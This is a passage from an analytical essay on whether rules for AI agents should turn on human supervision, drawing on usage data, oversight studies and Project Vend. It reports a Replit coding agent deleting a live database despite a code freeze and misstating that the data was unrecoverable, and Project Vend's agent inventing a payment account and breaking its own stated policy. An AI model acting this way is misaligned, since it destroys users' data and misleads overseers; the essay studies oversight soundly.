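Measuring the size of the effect would take an experiment in which the same agent handled the same claims with and without a reviewer. Usage records are a poor substitute because several things change at once. For example, Anthropic reports that its coding agent's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The drop in interventions is at least as likely to mean that the agent needed less help as that the earlier interventions were unnecessary, and the figures don't show how the work would have gone if people had kept intervening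 as often.

Incident reports could help, but only if they recorded how closely people were supervising the agent and somebody also counted the agents that caused no trouble. Suppose 30 out of 40 reported accidents involved unsupervised agents. That would suggest unsupervised agents were riskier if they made up a tenth of all agents, but safer if they made up nine tenths.

### Autonomy and risk in Anthropic's data

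The same Anthropic study also compares different agents. The company had Claude score each of nearly a million randomly chosen tool calls by customers' software from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. A low autonomy score means that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high one that it was operating independently. A risk score of 1 means that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and a score of 10 that it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. These are some of the groups with the highest averages for autonomy or risk:

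| What the agents were doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Putting software fixes into live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Checking that computer systems were working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
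| Planting disguised code to steal access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

A law based on autonomy would impose much stricter rules on the agent checking computer systems than on the one handling sodium. However, Anthropic chose the groups in the table because they were extreme on either autonomy or risk. They show that an agent can score high on one and low on the other, but not how often this happens. Across all the groups, most actions had low risk scores, autonomy varied more widely, and few groups scored high on both.

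The scores have several weaknesses. Claude assigned them, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic from inspecting the data by hand. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions, including much of the apparent data theft, were security tests, and it cannot tell whether the cryptocurrency trades really took place. Claude also judged each call separately, so an agent that lost a little on each of a thousand trades could look harmless.

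Anthropic's risk score reflects how much harm an action could do if it went wrong, but it reflects little of how likely the action is to go wrong. Supervision mostly changes that likelihood. A technician who watches the agent handle sodium may prevent an accident but does not make the sodium less reactive. The data therefore don't show how much supervision helps, though they do show that the potential harm varies greatly for reasons unrelated to supervision.

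Claude classed only 0.8% of the calls in the sample as irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. The share depends heavily on the work. For example, two of the refund agent's four actions in the kettle claim, the payment and the message, are hard to undo.

### How supervision changes with experience and difficulty

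Experienced users of the coding agent approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt it more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they are still monitoring it. The company advises governments not to require approval of every action, and to ask instead whether people can notice problems and step in. Anthropic sells these agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the advice is reasonable for programming, where people can test the work before releasing it. Interrupting is less useful when an agent decides refunds, because the customer receives the decision as soon as the agent sends it.

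People were involved in 87% of the customers' tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. IMDA lists complexity among the factors that make an agent's errors more likely, so people seem to supervise agents least on work where mistakes are more likely.

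### A shop with little to lose

Project Vend, the office shop that Anthropic had Claude run, combined low supervision with small losses. In the first phase, the agent decided what to stock, what to charge and how to answer customers, while people restocked the fridge. Anthropic reported that the agent passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It said it would stop offering discount codes, then resumed within days. Such mistakes could ruin a large retailer, but the losses here were small because the shop consisted of a small fridge with some baskets on top.

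Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Staff could still talk the agent into bad ideas. It was ready to sign a roughly $260 contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. It also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

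Anthropic also appointed a second agent as the shop's chief executive, to make the first one more disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic noticed that they shared many blind spots. A business that replaced its human reviewers with another agent could have the same problem.

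The shop still had some supervision, however, because Anthropic withheld access to a payment interface so that the agent would always check with a person before buying anything. The agent could set prices and give stock away without asking, but a person had some control over how much stock it could lose. Toohey (2025) reports in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* that even the loss at the Wall Street Journal took three weeks to build up, as reporters tricked the agent into giving everything away. Project Vend is therefore good evidence that a loosely supervised agent does little damage when it controls little, but we can't tell from it how much the small budget limited the damage and how much the check on purchases did.

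### A supervised agent with large payments

Now suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to prepare payments to its suppliers, and a finance officer checks every one. The agent prepares 20 payments a day averaging £500,000, and gets one in a thousand wrong, for example by using a fraudster's bank details. The officer catches 95% of the mistakes. Assume nobody can recover the money once it has gone, and each of the refund agent's mistakes costs someone £40.

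| Average loss per day | With a reviewer | Without a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | £160 | £320 |
| Supplier payments agent | £500 | £10,000 |

The payments agent makes far fewer mistakes and has a much better reviewer, but it still loses more on average under supervision than the refund agent does alone, because a single missed error would cost £500,000. These figures are invented, and smaller payments would reverse the order. But the example shows that removing supervision can make each agent riskier even when the level of supervision is a bad way to judge which of the two is riskier.

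*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) similarly contrasts an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars.

### Combining supervision with other measures

If supervision captures only part of the risk, regulators could use it as one measure among several, as Singapore's IMDA does in its framework. IMDA treats risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. An agent's level of autonomy is one factor in likelihood, along with the complexity of the task and of the system, and whether an outside company provides or operates the agent. Factors in severity include how much error the work can tolerate, whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Access to outside systems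 counts toward both likelihood and severity, because an agent that browses the web can pick up hidden instructions and can also send data out.

IMDA's case study of Dayos, a Singapore automation company, shows how a business might use such factors. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. The employee who made the request confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

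Dayos chose how closely to supervise each task based on how risky it judged the task to be. If most businesses do the same, unsupervised agents will mostly be those that can do little harm, so they will look safe in a survey. That wouldn't show that Dayos could safely stop reviewing the other requests. Similarly, the higher death rate in intensive care than on ordinary wards doesn't show that intensive care kills patients.

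Some of Dayos's own classifications are open to question. It puts access requests in the lowest group because staff can reverse them. Staff can withdraw access that the agent gave to the wrong person, but they can't retrieve any files that person has already copied.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), a white paper written with the consultancy Capgemini, describes an agent by seven features: its function, the breadth of its role, its predictability, its autonomy, its authority, its use case and its environment. The most useful distinction is between autonomy, which is how far an agent decides when and how to act, and authority, which is what it has permission to do, from reading data to full administrative control. A robot vacuum cleaner has medium autonomy because it finds its own way around a mapped home, but low authority because it can only sense, move and clean.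 A personal assistant gains authority when it goes from drafting messages to sending them, and the white paper recommends stronger controls at that point. For every agent, it recommends precautions that include minimal access to other systems and a log of all actions.

Gardhouse and colleagues likewise want rules for agents to look outward, at the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape what an agent does.

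Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, propose tracking three things over time: decision authority (who makes the decision), process autonomy (how far the system runs without human intervention), and accountability (who answers for the result and how people can challenge it). They use "authority" differently from the World Economic Forum. When the shop's employee has to approve a payment, the agent still has permission to use the payment service, but the employee makes the final decision.

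One of their examples is a financial algorithm that works with little human intervention. If it only flags possible fraud for a person to review, limited authority and clear accountability may be enough to govern it. If it declines transactions by itself, they think it needs stronger safeguards, even though it is equally independent in both cases.

Engin and Hand also want organisations to notice when authority shifts without anyone deciding to shift it. Doctors may come to trust an advisory system so much that they rarely overrule it, and the system then makes the decisions in practice. In the shop, the employee might overrule 6% of the agent's drafts in January and 0.5% in June. The agent's permissions would be the same, but the shop would have good reason to recheck some claims to find out whether the agent had improved or the employee had stopped reading the drafts.

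### Four properties of an agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the most detailed scheme. They grade four properties from 0 to 5:

- **Autonomy** is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. At level 3 the agent does most tasks by itself but needs a person's input for critical decisions, and at level 4 it does everything by itself in certain circumstances.
- **Efficacy** is how far the agent can affect its surroundings, taking into account how much those surroundings matter to people.
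- **Goal complexity** runs from a single goal that the agent pursues directly, through goals that it must divide and balance, to goals that it generates itself.
- **Generality** runs from one specific task to everything people can do with their minds.

They score efficacy on a grid that combines an agent's level of impact with its environment. An agent with a limited set of actions scores 1 in a simulated environment, 2 if it affects the world through people, and 3 if it acts physically. Each higher level of impact adds a point, and an agent that can only observe scores 0 in every environment.

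A rule based only on autonomy would treat AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools, since both score 3 for autonomy in the paper's examples. But they differ in efficacy. AlphaGo scores 1 because it can only affect a game, while Claude scores 3 because it can operate other software.

The same method applies to the refund agent and to a coding agent that writes and tests software. Suppose a programmer at one company approves each of the coding agent's commands, but those commands can change a live product. At another company, the agent works unsupervised on a sealed copy that staff can reset. Some of these levels are debatable.

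| Property | Refund agent, setting two | Refund agent, setting three | Coding agent, live product, each command approved | Coding agent, sealed copy, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Efficacy | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Goal complexity | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Generality | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The more closely supervised coding agent has greater efficacy, because a bad command that the programmer misses can break a product people are using. Adding up the scores would hide this difference. The ALFUS group found the same problem when it considered a single index for robots.

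Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use each property to help answer a different regulatory question. An agent's autonomy indicates how much monitoring it needs, and its efficacy indicates what safety measures it needs. The complexity of its goals suggests how hard it will be to test. The shop can test its refund agent on a thousand old claims with known answers, but an agent working on a large software project is harder to test because there may be many acceptable solutions and some faults may appear only later. Generality helps determine whether rules for one industry are enough. A refund agent fits within consumer law, but a general assistant might handle both refunds and job applications.

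The efficacy grid doesn't suit agents that handle money online. In setting three, the refund agent falls between two columns because its payments don't pass through a person, but it doesn't move physical objects either. The grid also gives the refund agent in setting two the same score as the coding agent on the sealed copy, although the refund agent pays real customers and the coding agent affects nothing outside the copy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grid as initial guidance and accept that it may need other weights, or extra measures such as speed, scale and reversibility.

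Efficacy also depends partly on supervision. Its middle column covers agents whose effects pass through people, so removing the employee's click can raise the refund agent's efficacy as well as its autonomy. A regulator that added the two scores would count part of that change twice.

### Whether several measures make a worse rule

A business has to know what the law requires before it switches an agent on. Four properties with six levels each allow 1,296 profiles, and a shop with two employees can't hire a lawyer to work out which one applies. Businesses would also have an incentive to choose the lower level whenever two seemed possible. Even careful experts can find it hard to classify a system. For example, the World Economic Forum classes its example of a robot vacuum cleaner as deterministic, meaning that it always behaves the same way in the same conditions, but then says it may take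 unspecified routes.

Engin and Hand accept that rules which change too quickly create uncertainty, but they argue that the law can provide certainty through an open process instead of fixed categories. A company would know what regulators measure, where the thresholds are and what evidence could change them. They compare this with lending, where banks score borrowers on continuous scales but move the cut-off for a loan as the economy changes. They would also keep categories such as the AI Act's risk levels and use the measurements to adjust oversight within them.

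This reply is only partly convincing. A bank can change its own cut-off at any time, but a shop has to follow one set by somebody else. Even if the shop knows how a threshold might move, it still doesn't know whether to buy an agent that could fall on the wrong side of it next year. Engin and Hand also admit that reliable measures of authority, autonomy and accountability still need extensive research.

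A simpler reply is that regulators can do the complicated work once and publish a short rule. Dayos's staff don't score each password reset, because the company has already decided which group password resets belong to. A legislature could similarly require a spending cap and a log for any agent with access to a payment service, and a person's approval for any single payment above £10,000. The refund agent would need the cap and the log in settings two and three, and the supplier payments agent would also need the finance officer's approval. Each business could tell what it had to do from its agent's permissions and the size of the payments.

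That rule would not cover an agent that never pays anyone but can disclose patients' records, so the legislature would need another rule for sensitive data and perhaps another for dangerous equipment. The law would become longer, but each business would have to read only the parts that applied to what its agent could do.

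## Whether human supervisors catch an agent's mistakes

A rule that a person must approve every payment above £10,000 prevents losses only if that person notices when a payment is wrong. In the supplier payments example, a finance officer catches 95% of an agent's mistakes, and in the refund example, an employee catches half, but both figures were invented. In experiments with AI agents, people have mostly caught much less than 95% of mistakes, and some have caught less than half.

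### Why reliable machines are hard to check

Engineers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, but then rely on people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problems this causes in industrial plants and aircraft.

One problem is that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Companies tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone approving one refund after another could easily start clicking without noticing what they are approving.

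Supervisors' skills also fade without use. Bainbridge reported a concern that the people then monitoring automated plants relied on what they had learned by running them manually, and that later operators would lack this knowledge. Similarly, an employee who decided refund claims for ten years before the shop bought its agent may spot a mistake that a new colleague, who has only approved the agent's drafts, would miss.

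Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The person cannot follow every step as it happens, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That is too pessimistic for the refund agent, because the shop uses it to save labour and its staff can decide claims themselves. An employee can check the kettle claim by reading the order date and the returns policy, but has limited time and attention.

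Improving the agent makes the attention problem worse. If it gets 2% of 400 daily claims wrong, the reviewer has about one mistake to catch an hour. At 0.2%, there is less than one a day, and the reviewer has even less reason to expect it. For this reason, Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on operator training.

Lawmakers have nevertheless relied heavily on human review. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that people mostly cannot do what such policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and help vendors and agencies avoid accountability. The concern about accountability is close to Elish's "moral crumple zone". Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes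 works. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Green's paper is about government and predates today's AI agents, but commercial reviewers have similar difficulties. In comments on Google's Gmail, Green says that the people overseeing such systems have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

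### People checking agents' work

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and a comment exposed the problem. In the remaining two, it had a hidden fault that the tests missed. The researchers had warned participants that passing the tests did not prove the code was right.

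Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden faults for which there were results. They rarely realized they had missed one. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the supervisors did some checking beyond the required tests, but it was often the wrong kind. In 23 cases they did a general check, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In another five they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. In five cases they produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it.

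One task was to add up a club member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could find this fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Participants fixed 75% of the faults in this task but only 8% in the hardest one, so the average of 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose.

People could catch a smaller share of mistakes in ordinary work. Four of the six tasks contained a fault, which gave participants much more reason for suspicion than a usually reliable agent would. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check serious work more carefully.

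Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

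In the second study, participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct, using one of three summaries of its work:

- With a flowchart of the agent's steps, they caught 39% of the wrong answers.
- With a written explanation linked to screenshots, they caught 52%.
- With a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed, they caught 65%.

Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. But participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps can still include a wrong price, just as the refund agent can look up the right order and policy but overlook the extension for December purchases.

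These participants also had far more time than the shop's employee. They spent an average of five to nine minutes on each wrong answer, including time to think aloud and write down their reasons. At nine minutes each, one reviewer could check about 53 claims in a working day rather than 400.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display based on the checklist. It helped people find errors faster than the agent's usual display did, by 0.65 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results are spread), but raised overall accuracy by only 0.18, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When people missed an error, their confidence in the agent was 0.85 standard deviations higher. These estimates are rough because the study had so few participants, but they suggest that a better display may not solve the problem.

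### Overruling an AI without correcting it

A reviewer who often disagrees with an AI may still fail to correct its mistakes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested this at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which one in each pair to hire or lend to.

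Some participants decided alone. Others received recommendations from either a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but those people followed its advice as often as the other group followed the fair AI's.

Without an AI, participants tended to favour women. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

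But participants often overruled both AIs, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little more than chance. The generic AI's bias still affected the results, so a reviewer could meet Colorado's condition of not defaulting to the system's output and still let discrimination through.

This matters most for decisions that depend on judgement. Participants in the experiment had no fact that would prove a particular recommendation wrong, whereas a refund claim usually has a right answer in the returns policy. They also had little at stake, earning only a few euros. In follow-up interviews and workshops, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. The Commission's *Understanding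 the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that organisations should stop relying on individual overseers and build a wider system that monitors results and gives feedback to the people making decisions.

### Conditions in which people did better

People are much better at dealing with a fault once something draws attention to it. Participants in the coding experiment readily identified faults that made the tests fail. Seeing a test fail may also have made them more careful for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect may be weaker than it looks.

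Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". In the shop, this would mean that the agent stops and refers a claim to staff when it can't find an order, instead of guessing which one the customer meant. It wouldn't help with the kettle, because an agent that overlooks the extended returns period has no sign that anything is wrong.

Skill at the task also helped people catch mistakes. In the coding experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although the advanced and beginner groups had only six or seven people each. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Anthropic's study found that experienced users supervise agents differently, but they may not be any better at finding faults.

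Feedback is more promising. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. In the second round, their checks were better targeted, though not more frequent, and they understood the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement. A shop could give similar feedback by telling its employee which of the refusals they approved turned out to be wrong.

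Participants also spent longer on the faults they caught, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those they missed. This doesn't prove that extra time makes people better reviewers, because someone who finds a fault then has to fix it. But 72 seconds seems too short for anyone to do the same checks.

What the reviewer can do may also matter. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people working with agents did better than agents alone. The systems they discuss let users change the plan or take over the browser, for example, while the shop's employee in setting two can only accept or reject. Several participants in their own study asked for another option when an agent requested approval.

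The most useful change to the refund agent might be to have it show its assumptions. An employee who reads "Assumed: returns close after 30 days" beside a December order date has a good chance of catching the mistake. The employee could also decide a few claims from scratch every day to stay in practice, though that would leave even less time for the other claims. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift.

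### What approval is worth in the shop

As before, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each of the day's 400 claims, and the agent gets eight of them wrong. Suppose the reviewer costs the shop £160 a day. The table shows the losses prevented by requiring approval if each mistake costs someone £40, as with the kettle, or £400.

| Share of mistakes caught | Mistakes that reach customers | Loss prevented at £40 each | Loss prevented at £400 each |
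|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | £32 | £320 |
| 25% | 6 | £80 | £800 |
| 39% | 4.9 | £125 | £1,248 |
| 50% | 4 | £160 | £1,600 |
| 75% | 2 | £240 | £2,400 |
| 90% | 0.8 | £288 | £2,880 |

When each mistake costs £40, approval pays for itself only if the reviewer catches at least half of them. At 39%, the rate in the coding experiment, the shop spends £160 to prevent £125 of losses. When each mistake costs £400, catching one in 20 is enough. If a better agent gets 0.2% of claims wrong, even a perfect reviewer prevents only £32 of losses a day at £40 a mistake.

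The table leaves out correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrules. Wrongly changing 1% of the 392 correct decisions a day creates about four new mistakes, which cancels the benefit of catching half of the agent's mistakes. This risk is real, because participants in the study of the three summaries failed to confirm up to 17% of the correct answers, although some of them only said they lacked enough information.

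Suppose the shop grows to 4,000 claims a day and still has one reviewer, who has 7.2 seconds for each. The agent makes 80 mistakes a day. If the reviewer catches only a tenth of them, the review costs £160 and prevents £320 of losses, but 72 customers still receive a wrong decision. Approval can therefore save the shop money while giving each customer very little protection, and a law that treated this shop as closely supervised would reward it for a cursory check.

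The shop could instead have the reviewer check a random 40 of its 400 claims, spending 12 minutes on each. On average, the sample would contain 0.8 mistakes. A reviewer who catches 90% of those would find 0.72, and about 7.3 would still reach customers. Checking all 400 claims less carefully would therefore prevent more mistakes if the reviewer catches more than 9% of them.

Random checks are more useful for finding causes. Over 20 working days the reviewer would find about 14 mistakes. If half of them involved the December extension, the shop could correct the agent's instructions and perhaps halve the agent's mistakes to four a day. That would help customers as much as having the reviewer approve every claim and catch half the errors, and the improvement would last after the reviewer moved on to other work.

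The shop could do better still by choosing which claims to check. Suppose the agent refuses 40 claims a day, and six of its eight mistakes are wrongful refusals. If the reviewer spends 12 minutes on each refusal before it goes out and catches 90% of the wrong ones, only 2.6 mistakes a day reach customers. This works only if the mistakes are concentrated in a group the shop can identify, and it doesn't catch wrongful payments.

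### Limits set before the agent acts

If people are poor at catching individual mistakes, they could put more of their effort into deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. The person responsible for the agent writes down four things:

- what the agent should achieve, and which goals come first when they conflict;
- which actions, tools and data it may use;
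- which values and commitments it should take into account when no specific rule settles a case;
- when it must stop and refer a decision to a person.

The shop might tell the refund agent to put correct decisions ahead of fast ones, pay no more than £50, give customers the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous dates, and pass any injury claim to staff. Of these rules, the runtime can reliably enforce only the £50 cap.

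People then inspect the agent's records and revise these terms. Inspection can reveal problems that approving individual actions may not. In Baum and colleagues' example, the research leader's agent turns down meetings, and each refusal is reasonable because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. Someone approving one refusal at a time could easily miss this pattern, but it would be obvious in a list of the week's refusals.

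Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set controls beforehand, planned work with agents, monitored them and reviewed the results. The interviews show that these methods are practical for at least some skilled users, but they don't measure how many mistakes the methods prevent.

Baum and colleagues present a philosophical account, not a test, and they accept that anticipatory oversight can turn into "oversight theatre", in which a company writes policies and keeps records that change nothing. Anticipatory oversight also takes a lot of time, since someone has to keep reading the records and revising the terms. It requires that agents follow the terms reliably, that people can read the records, and that changes take effect quickly. Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet these conditions,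 and they want companies to delay using high-risk agents that can't. Their account covers a single person responsible for an agent, and they say it needs further work before it can apply to an institution such as a company.

### Reviewing the process instead of every decision

*The red flag for AI?* (Palmer, 2026) makes a related proposal to apply human review to the system as a whole. Palmer, who works in cyber security, compares requiring human approval of every decision to a British law of 1865 that made someone carry a red flag 60 yards ahead of each self-propelled vehicle. He accepts that reviewers need authority, competence and independence from the AI's output, but objects to making them review each decision before it takes effect. He prefers testing before use, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs that halt a faulty system, and quick ways to challenge and correct a decision. People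 would still review a small class of decisions that seriously affect someone.

The refund figures give this proposal some support, since finding a common cause can prevent as many mistakes as approving every claim. But Palmer offers no comparable evidence, and his suggestion that a different AI model could do much of the reviewing needs testing. In Project Vend, the second agent shared many of the first one's blind spots, but both ran on the same model.

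Palmer also quotes the opposing view of the Global Privacy Assembly, an association of privacy authorities. The Assembly said in 2025 that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek a remedy only after a decision has affected them. This objection is strong when the harm is hard to reverse, such as losing a home, but weaker when a shop can correct the mistake by paying a kettle refund a week late.

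Organisations can combine several kinds of review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hiring example in which a hiring manager judges whether the AI's evaluation of each applicant is adequate, a technician monitors the system's overall performance, and compliance officers assess whether reported problems are matters of fairness. This division fits what the experiments found. The hiring manager may know that an applicant's career gap was parental leave, while the technician can see that the AI is rejecting women more often than men.

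### Whether these methods count as supervision

Setting limits and reviewing the process are both supervision in the broad sense, because people direct what the agent does and review it. Many of the proposed rules use a narrower test. The table applies some of these rules to the shop in setting three, assuming for comparison that each rule covers the shop's decisions. A regulator or court might read some of the rules differently.

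| Rule | Limits set in advance | Later review of the process |
|---|---|---|
| UK rules on automated decisions | Probably not: no person takes part in the decision | No, for the same reason |
| California's privacy rules | No: no person considers the output before the decision | No |
| Osogami's limit on consecutive actions | Only when the agent stops and refers a case to a person | No |
| Interface's levels of autonomy | Partly: fewer tools and narrower tasks mean a lower level | Unclear |
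| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Probably, alongside the power to step in | Partly: people must also be able to intervene |

The entry for limits under the AI Act follows Baum and colleagues, who argue that anticipatory oversight fits Article 14 because the Act requires effective oversight and reviewing every action an agent takes is ineffective. They want it to add to people's power to intervene, not replace it. The Act also requires oversight measures to match a system's risks, autonomy and context, so whether anticipatory oversight fits could depend on the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

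Under the narrower tests, a shop that caps payments, tests its agent and corrects the causes of mistakes counts as unsupervised, even if it treats more customers correctly than a shop whose employee approves every claim without checking it carefully. If the law used that classification to set testing or insurance requirements, it would put the heavier burden on the safer shop.

The same classification makes more sense when it gives customers a right to human intervention, as the UK rules do. A payment cap can't replace that right, because it doesn't help a customer whose £3,000 refund the agent has wrongly refused. The shop's limits on the agent should therefore affect what precautions the law requires of the shop, but they shouldn't remove the customer's right to have a person consider her case.

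## Whether supervision can be measured and rules based on it evaded

Even if a legislature settled on a fair test of supervision, an inspector would still have to find out what the shop's staff did on a particular day. The shop would know much more about that than the inspector, and it might save money by overstating how close its supervision was.

### Why supervision is hard to observe

The level of supervision can change from one claim to the next. Suppose staff approve every refund until the last hour of an eight-hour day, when a queue has built up and the manager lets the agent pay by itself. If claims arrive evenly, 50 of the day's 400 go through in setting three. The manager may sincerely say that a person approves the shop's refunds, although one claim in eight had no such approval.

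Supervision can also weaken so slowly that nobody notices. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes financial firms that first use agents only to support decisions, then relax the confirmation requirements step by step. The agent ends up with the powers of a high-risk system while the firm still governs it as a cautious pilot project.

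Knowing which product a business uses doesn't reveal how closely people supervise it either. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents using the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* and found that a single product could offer ordinary chat at level 1 and a "deep research" function at levels 3 to 5. In HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, actions need approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval.

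Agents also delegate to other agents. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, point out that one agent may talk to the user while it runs many sub-agents that never wait for a person. In the shop, an employee might approve every refund while a separate fraud-checking agent freezes customers' accounts by itself. An inspector who only checked for a human in the loop would find the employee and could miss the frozen accounts.

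### The Replit deletion

Stated supervision can differ from what the software enforces, as when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025. The user, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). He had also declared a freeze on changes. The deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

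If an inspector had asked Lemkin about supervision the day before, he would have said that the agent needed his approval. That would have been an honest description of his instructions, but nothing in the software made the agent wait for approval.

Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but that he recovered it manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced new safeguards, including automatic separation of test databases from live ones and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, but Masad confirmed the deletion. His safeguards changed what the agent could do, which an inspector can check far more easily than the instructions it was given.

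### Reading the code

Cihon and colleagues propose measuring autonomy by reading an agent's code without running it. They tested the idea on ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for agents. Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five features:

- the actions it can take;
- how far its surroundings are restricted;
- whether the exchanges between its agents are fixed, limited or open-ended;
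- how it involves people;
- how well people can see what it is doing.

To score human involvement, they looked for a setting in the code that determines whether an agent asks a person after every step, continues until a person ends the task, or never asks. Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy score on this feature.

The researchers agreed fairly well, scoring 0.64 overall on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They scored 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for the actions an agent can take. This gives some support to the case for rules based on supervision, because human involvement was easier to classify than the agent's possible actions.

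The scores could still be wrong despite this agreement. Cihon and colleagues describe two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as each having one sub-agent that involves a person and others that work without one. Yet Dream Team received the highest autonomy score for human involvement and GraphRAG the lowest. Even the strictest setting can mislead, because an agent that asks for a reply after every step may carry on after a delay without a person answering, if its developer has given it an automatic reply. Cihon and colleagues also wonder whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several ways of finding information. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

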